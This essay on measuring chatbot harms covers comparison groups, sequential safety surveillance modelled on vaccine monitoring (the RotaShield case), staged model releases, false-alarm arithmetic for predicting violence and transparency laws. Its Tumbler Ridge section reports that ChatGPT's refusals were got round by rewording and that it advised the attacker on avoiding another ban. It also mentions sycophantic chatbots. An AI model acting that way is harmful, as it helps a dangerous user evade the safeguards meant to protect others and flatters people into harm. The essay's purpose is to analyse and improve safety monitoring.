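All these designs compare AI use with something else, and the choice of comparison can reverse the result. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that a chatbot has an effect only relative to what people would otherwise have been doing. He describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the chatbot and stranger groups, and did not fall in the other two. The chatbot therefore looks good compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger, and the experiment did not compare it with spending time with a friend.

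Tappin wants researchers to find out what chatbot use replaces, for whom and how much, before they call it harmful. In research on sycophancy, for example, Cheng and colleagues found that chatbots endorse people's actions more often than humans do, but they compared chatbots with strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. A user's own friends might flatter them as much as a chatbot does. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulation that leads people to a harmful decision they "would not have otherwise taken", but Tappin could find no explanation of "otherwise" in the law or its guidelines.

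The argument is right, and it applies to rare harms as much as to averages. But evidence that chatbots mostly replace something harmless or worse would not show that they are safe for everyone, because different people give up different things. Suppose 990,000 of a million users would otherwise have watched videos, and chatbots make them slightly less lonely. The other 10,000 would have talked to a friend who questioned their odd ideas, and losing those conversations raises their yearly risk of a delusion from 1 to 2 percent. The average user is better off, but 100 more people have a delusion each year.

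The right comparison also depends on who is asking. A parent may want to know whether a teenager would be safer without any chatbot. A company deciding whether to release an update needs to know whether the new model is more dangerous than the current one. The second question is much easier to answer because the company controls both models and can give each to a random group of users.

### Testing the data every week

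A company or health agency would want to repeat whatever comparison it uses as new data arrive, but each repeat is another chance to mistake a coincidence for a harm. If researchers test the accumulated data ten times at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. With 50 tests it is about 32 percent, and it approaches 100 percent if they keep testing indefinitely.

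American vaccine researchers solved this problem with the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. It builds on a test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which measures how much more probable the data are if the exposure multiplies the risk by a chosen number than if it has no effect. Researchers rarely know which number to choose, and *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) explains that a poor choice can delay or prevent a signal. MaxSPRT instead uses the multiplier that best fits the data.

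For c observed cases and m expected cases, that multiplier is simply c / m. When cases occur independently (a Poisson distribution), the test statistic is

log likelihood ratio = c × ln(c / m) − (c − m), or 0 if c is not above m

For 20 cases against an expected 10, this gives 20 × 0.693 − 10 = 3.863. The data are therefore about 48 times (e^3.863) as probable if the rate has doubled as if it has not changed. Researchers recalculate the statistic each time they check the data and declare a signal as soon as it reaches a critical value. They set this value in advance so that the chance of any false alarm over the whole programme is 5 percent. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact critical values, which rise with the planned length of the programme.

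| Planned length, in expected cases | Critical value | Do 20 cases against 10 give a signal? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.628 | Yes |
| 60 | 3.856 | Yes, barely |
| 80 | 3.911 | No |

In a single test, 16 cases against an expected 10 would be statistically significant. With continuous monitoring, even the shortest programme in the table needs 20 at that point, because checking every week requires a higher threshold.

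The method can also signal on too little evidence at the start, when one case against an expected 0.009 is enough. Kulldorff and Silva therefore recommend requiring at least three to six cases before a signal. For a doubled risk and a planned length of 20 expected cases, requiring six cases slightly shortens the average time to a signal and raises the chance of detection from 92 to 95 percent, because ruling out very early signals lowers the critical value for later ones.

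If AI use caused psychosis in one user in 10,000 each year, the annual rate would rise from 25 to 35 per 100,000. A health system with a million users would expect 250 cases a year without this effect, and would typically get a signal of the increase after about 11 weeks. If AI use caused psychosis in one user in 100,000, the rate would rise only from 25 to 26, and the same system would need more than 20 years to get a signal.

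MaxSPRT corrects for chance, but not for a wrong expected count. In a system with a million users, the analyst who forgot that chatbot users are young would get a false signal after about five months. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a similar problem that vaccine researchers found when they tested their system on old data. An older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its gentler replacement, although earlier trials had suggested the opposite. The rate of recorded seizures had been changing over time, probably because data collection had improved. Records of AI-related delusions are likely to have the same problem now that clinicians have begun to ask about chatbots.

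A comparison group observed at the same time protects against this, because better recording affects both groups. With groups of equal size, a cases in the exposed group and b in the other, the statistic becomes

log likelihood ratio = a × ln[2a / (a + b)] + b × ln[2b / (a + b)], or 0 if a is not above b

Lieu and colleagues used this version to watch for facial paralysis after a new meningitis vaccine. The statistic was 1.39 after two cases among vaccinated adolescents and none in the comparison group. A third case among the vaccinated raised it to 2.08, then a case in the comparison group lowered it to 0.52, and by week 44 it was zero. Five cases among the vaccinated and none in the comparison group would have crossed the critical value of 2.89. This version needs more cases than a test against a known expected count, because the comparison count is also subject to chance. Twenty cases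 score 3.86 against a known expectation of 10, but only 1.70 against 10 cases in a comparison group.

### The first rotavirus vaccine

RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine in the United States, caused a harm about as rare as the one-in-10,000 example in these calculations. It protected infants against severe diarrhoea, and regulators licensed it in August 1998. In trials of RotaShield and similar vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another, compared with 1 of 4,633 given a placebo. Chance could easily explain the difference. The manufacturer listed the condition as a possible side effect, and experts recommended watching for it.

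By 7 July 1999, the US national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in infants given rotavirus vaccine, according to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* from CDC, the US public health agency. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by then, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance in the week after a dose. Only 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within that week, so simply comparing observed and expected cases would not have shown a risk from the vaccine.

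CDC did not clear the vaccine, because it knew that many cases go unreported. It also had early results from two small studies. At a Californian health plan, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but with only three cases among vaccinated infants, the plausible range for that ratio was 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, five vaccinated infants had developed the condition, all within two weeks of a dose. Neither study was conclusive, but in July 1999, less than a year after the vaccine was licensed, CDC recommended postponing its use because all three sources suggested that it raised the risk.

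A larger investigation in 19 states had begun in May, after nine reports. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, analysed its data with two of the designs described above. The case-control comparison gave an odds ratio of 21.7, and the case series gave a rate ratio of 29.4. The two designs depend on different assumptions, so their agreement was much more convincing than either result alone. Murphy and colleagues estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. In October 1999, CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

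Lieu and colleagues applied weekly MaxSPRT to the episode retrospectively and found a signal in week 16, in May 1999. That was about when doctors' reports were starting to attract attention, so the method would not have detected the problem much earlier. But it would have provided a rate, which voluntary reports cannot.

This harm was visible because the extra cases were concentrated soon after vaccination. Over a whole year, one or two extra cases per 10,000 infants raise the risk by only about 20 to 40 percent, but CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the risk in the two weeks after the first dose at 20 to 30 times the usual level. Doctors also knew the date of each dose, could confirm the diagnosis with an X-ray, and had no reason to think that a bowel obstruction had led anyone to get vaccinated. Researchers have none of these advantages when a delusion grows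 over months of daily chatting. The closest equivalent to a dose date is the day a user's model changes.

The rotavirus vaccines that succeeded RotaShield show why monitoring needs to continue after approval. *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* notes that their trials each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's, and found no link to intussusception. Surveillance after approval then found 1 to 6 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 in several countries, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors.

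### A staged release with a comparison group

A chatbot company could build a better system than the vaccine researchers had, because it can decide at random who gets a new model first. OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update also had a comparison group, but it tracked ratings and use. To find severe harm, a system would need to track a few serious outcomes chosen in advance, such as new signs of delusion that a clinician has confirmed from the logs, or psychiatric admissions among users who have agreed to link their health records.

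The company would give the new model to one random group, keep an equal group on the old one, and calculate the MaxSPRT statistic every week. It should not let volunteers go first, since the most vulnerable users may be less likely to volunteer. People with several accounts should get the same model on all of them. If users switch groups or leave, the analysis should still count them in their original group. Otherwise, the comparison will have the same problems as one in which users choose their own model.

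The table gives the typical time to a signal if the old model's users have 25 new cases per 100,000 a year, the company finds every case immediately, and the critical value is 4.

| Users in each group | New model harms 1 in 10,000 a year | New model harms 1 in 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25 weeks | 40 years |
| 10 million | 2.5 weeks | 4 years |
| 100 million | 2 days | 21 weeks |

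Real monitoring would take longer than the table shows. If the company detected only one case in ten, every time would be ten times as long. False alarms would also delay the signal, even if they were equally common in both groups. With two false alarms for every real case among the old model's users, a signal for the more common harm in groups of 10 million would take about 7 weeks instead of 2.5.

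A harm that takes three months to develop will not appear in a two-week test, however many people are in it. A company could release a new model to nearly everyone after the first weeks and keep a random 1 percent on the old version for another six months. For ChatGPT that would be 12 million people, enough to detect a harm to one in 10,000 but not one in 100,000. Some would complain about missing the new features, and others would move to a competitor.

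Because both groups use a chatbot, the comparison would reveal only harms that the new model adds. To find harms that both versions share, the company would need a trial like the one proposed earlier, in which some consenting heavy users get a safer version.

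## From a statistical signal to action

When a staged release gives a signal of harm, the company can withdraw or change the new model without knowing which users it harmed. But to call the police about a user who is about to hurt somebody, the company has to identify that person correctly, and a mistake is much harder to undo.

Suppose that a company gives a new model to 10 million randomly chosen users and keeps another 10 million on the old one. The new model causes a delusion in one user in 10,000, or 1,000 people, and a classifier catches 990 of them. For simplicity, suppose that nobody has a delusion for any other reason. The classifier also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of each group, so the company sees about 10,000 flagged users on the old model and 10,990 on the new one. Chance would typically move the difference by about 145, so the company can be almost certain that the new model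 is doing harm. But any one flagged user of the new model has only a 9 percent chance of having a delusion.

### Predicting who will be violent

Serious violence is rarer than that, so a test for it would produce many more false positives for each correct identification. Suppose one user in a million will commit serious violence in the coming year, and a test identifies these people with 99 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity. The table shows the results of applying this test to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

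| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Will commit serious violence | 1,188 | 12 |
| Will not | About 1.2 million | About 1,198.8 million |

The test misses hardly anyone, but it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each correct one. Any real test is likely to be far worse, because it would have to predict from typed messages what somebody will do months later. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways, and that the line between harmless and harmful uses can be subtle.

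To produce only one false alarm for each correct alarm, the test could wrongly flag only one person in a million. To establish that rate by the rule of three, the company would have to run the test on three million people without a false alarm, then wait a year to confirm that none of them had become violent. Repeating the test adds false alarms. If it wrongly flags a different 0.1 percent of users every week, it will wrongly flag about 5 percent of them over a year, or 60 million people.

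Human review helps a great deal. If reviewers dismiss 99 percent of the 1.2 million false alarms and keep 90 percent of the correct ones, about 12,000 harmless people and 1,070 dangerous ones remain, or 11 to one. These rates may be optimistic too, because the reviewers read the same words as the classifier and a convincing fantasy could fool both.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. She was 18. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that she killed her mother and sibling at home and then shot dead an educator and five students.

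OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not refer her to the police because they did not find "credible and imminent planning". In its first public statement, quoted in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company gave the threshold for referral as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

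OpenAI has said little publicly about what it had flagged. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) gives more detail, based on three unnamed sources and parts of the chat history that its reporter reviewed. The attacker had used the first account to discuss possible acts of violence, including a mass shooting at a shopping mall. She later told ChatGPT that she had named a real mall and herself as the perpetrator, but that the scenario wasn't real. The magazine also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that some of OpenAI's safety staff had urged the company to alert the authorities.

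After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had released her name. Mother Jones reports that she used it to discuss firearms and explosives and to ask about earlier school shootings. ChatGPT refused some requests, but she got round the refusals by repeating or rewording her requests, and it also gave her advice on avoiding another ban. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions. Victims and their families have filed more than three dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT deepened her fixation and pushed her towards the attack, which OpenAI denies.

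O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria several months before her letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the new criteria, someone may be considered dangerous even without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would have referred the account. The company also promised the Canadian government a direct contact for police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of its automated systems' thresholds. DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

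The old threshold looks clearly wrong in this case, but the case is widely known only because an attack followed. Judging the threshold fairly requires knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and how many of their owners went on to attack anyone. O'Leary gave neither number. It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Police already knew about the attacker's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, then later returned them. News of a planned mall shooting might have led them to take the guns away again, or only to make one more visit with no result.

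### Where to set the threshold

One way to think about the threshold is to refer a user if

chance of an attack × chance that a referral prevents it × harm of the attack > chance of no attack × harm of a mistaken referral

Suppose that an attack is as bad as 10,000 mistaken referrals and that police prevent half of the attacks they hear about. Then a referral is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above one in 5,001. For each person flagged by the imaginary test, that chance is about one in 1,000, so OpenAI would report all 1.2 million of them under this rule.

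That can't be right, because the other terms aren't fixed. Police forces that received 3,300 reports a day would stop reading them carefully, and the chance of preventing an attack would fall towards zero. The harm of each mistaken report could also rise, because more people would hear of police visits and become afraid to talk. OpenAI told CityNews that it avoids over-enforcement partly because an unannounced police visit can be distressing. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer quoted in The Straits Times, warned against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement".

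The loss of trust could be serious. OpenAI's referral rule concerns harm to others, but a suicidal user may not know that. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If fear of the police stopped 5 percent of them from confiding in ChatGPT, and ChatGPT would have persuaded one in 100 of those 60,000 people to seek help, 600 fewer people would seek it. People planning violence would also learn to say less, so a lower threshold could catch fewer of them than expected.

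Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies youth violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, told the same newspaper that the failure to refer the attacker was "a missed opportunity", though she acknowledged that protecting privacy is difficult. The arithmetic partly supports her view, provided that people review the flags first. The 13,000 users left after review in the example would have about a one-in-12 chance of violence, well above the threshold in the formula. Reporting them would produce about 36 referrals a day worldwide, which police could probably handle.

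OpenAI reports far fewer people than that. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). That is a little over two a day, or one during the quarter for every 6 million weekly users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for this figure. The reviewers could be careful and send the police only strong cases, or they could be missing most of the dangerous ones.

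### Responses short of a referral

Many more false alarms are acceptable when the response is milder. If ChatGPT shows a helpline number to 1,000 people who don't need it, each of them loses a few seconds.

The mildest response is to make the model safer for everyone, which doesn't require identifying individual users. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, and would stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons even when a question looked harmless. As a result, historians, novelists and curious teenagers will get less useful answers.

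There is evidence that models have not always replied well to people in crisis. Mills Rodrigo describes an earlier test in which chatbots given simulated mental health scenarios responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts only 80 percent of the time. Jared Moore, who later led the study of delusional chat logs, ran the test with colleagues. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes the company's tests with long simulated conversations, but these measure the model's replies, not what happens to users.

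OpenAI also has ChatGPT direct people in distress to local crisis services, and to emergency help in the most serious cases. Its April 2026 post gives no figures on how many of them make contact or what happens next.

Under the October changes, ChatGPT can end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. Ending the chat at least stops that conversation from feeding the fixation. But the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another account, and others could switch to a competitor.

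Someone who knows the user may be able to judge the danger better than a reviewer can. A mother probably knows whether her son is writing a crime novel and whether there is a gun in the house. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get an alert if OpenAI's system and its reviewers detect possible acute distress. Since July 2026, they can also get one if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. But a report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit, found that parents often got an alert late or not at all after a teenager had talked to ChatGPT about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

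In April 2026, OpenAI announced a similar feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. People who are becoming paranoid about their family seem unlikely to have signed up unless they did so while they were well.

The strongest responses begin with human review. Trained staff examine flagged accounts in context, and a limited number of cases get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. At least one referral led to a court case. OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described plans to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian article that relays the German newspaper *Bild*. A court gave the man eight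 years' probation, banned him from contacting her or owning a gun, and ordered him to wear an electronic tag for two years.

The referral may well have protected her, though nobody can know what he would have done. A single success is also weak evidence about referrals in general, because a police visit to a harmless person rarely makes the news. OpenAI could follow up every referral and publish how many the police considered credible.

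A randomised trial is feasible for the milder responses, though it would be wrong to randomise referrals for people who seem about to kill someone. Suppose that 1 percent of users who show signs of suicidal planning need emergency care within a month, and that a better response would cut this to 0.75 percent. Detecting the difference would take about 22,000 people per group, and ChatGPT has many times that many such users in a week. Everyone could keep the existing crisis message while a random half also received the new response. The researchers would need consent and access to health records, which would make recruitment harder.

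### Who can check a company's counts

Almost everything known about these responses comes from the companies themselves. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, concludes that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable incident reporting. By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed laws on chatbots, but rules on chatbot behavior don't necessarily require companies to publish data. The table covers three laws that could lead to published data, and OpenAI's own plan.

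| Source of data | Position at the end of 2026 | What outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | In force since January 2026, with the first annual reports due from July 2027 | A count without a denominator |
| Serious-incident rules in the EU AI Act | In force since August 2025 for the most capable general-purpose models | An incident list, which goes to regulators |
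| Researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act | Open since October 2025, for very large platforms and search engines only | Possibly rates with denominators |
| OpenAI's Community Safety Report | First edition due in early 2027 | Not yet clear |

As enacted in 2025, California's law requires companies to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. They don't have to report how many people use the product, how many different people received a referral or how often the classifier was wrong. A company's count could double because its users are in more distress, because it has twice as many users or because its classifier has become more sensitive. A company that missed most crises would report a reassuringly low number. New York's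 similar law lacks some of California's reporting requirements, according to Mills Rodrigo.

The EU AI Act counts a death or serious harm to someone's health as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office. A separate rule covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, but a general chatbot usually isn't one. To know whether it must report a suicide, a company has to decide whether its chatbot led to the death, which is often what is in dispute. Like the reports drug regulators receive, these reports could alert officials to a new kind of harm, but they would not show how common it was.

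Only the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a way to get the data needed to calculate rates. Once the European Commission has designated a service with at least 45 million monthly EU users as very large, approved researchers can request its internal data. The research must concern risks to the public, which can include serious harm to mental health. A researcher could therefore ask for the number of flagged users, the total number of users and a sample for checking the classifier in one request. For ChatGPT, the data available would depend largely on how much of the product a designation covers. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, which meets other duties under the same law, covers ChatGPT Search. Access to search data alone could leave out a months-long conversation in which the user never searched the web.

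Courts can also force companies to disclose records. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026 for failing to warn the police. The province also wants the chat logs released, according to the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*. The logs could show in detail what OpenAI's reviewers saw and what ChatGPT replied, but only for one user.

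Lists of cases have the same limitation. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, an aggregator's account of a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024, describes a list of more than 30 attacks or plots in which AI had reportedly helped. Asked about the number involving ChatGPT, OpenAI's Brian Fishman said it was unsurprising because ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot. His point is fair, but testing it requires the number of cases per user for each chatbot.

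OpenAI already publishes some totals voluntarily. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. The company plans to update its Community Safety Report every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. If the report gives only the number of referrals, readers won't be able to interpret a rise from 200 to 400. The report would be much more useful if it also gave the number of active users, the number of accounts reviewed, the share of referrals that police found credible, and the results of re-reviewing a random sample of dismissed accounts. An outside auditor could check each of these figures without publishing anyone's conversations.
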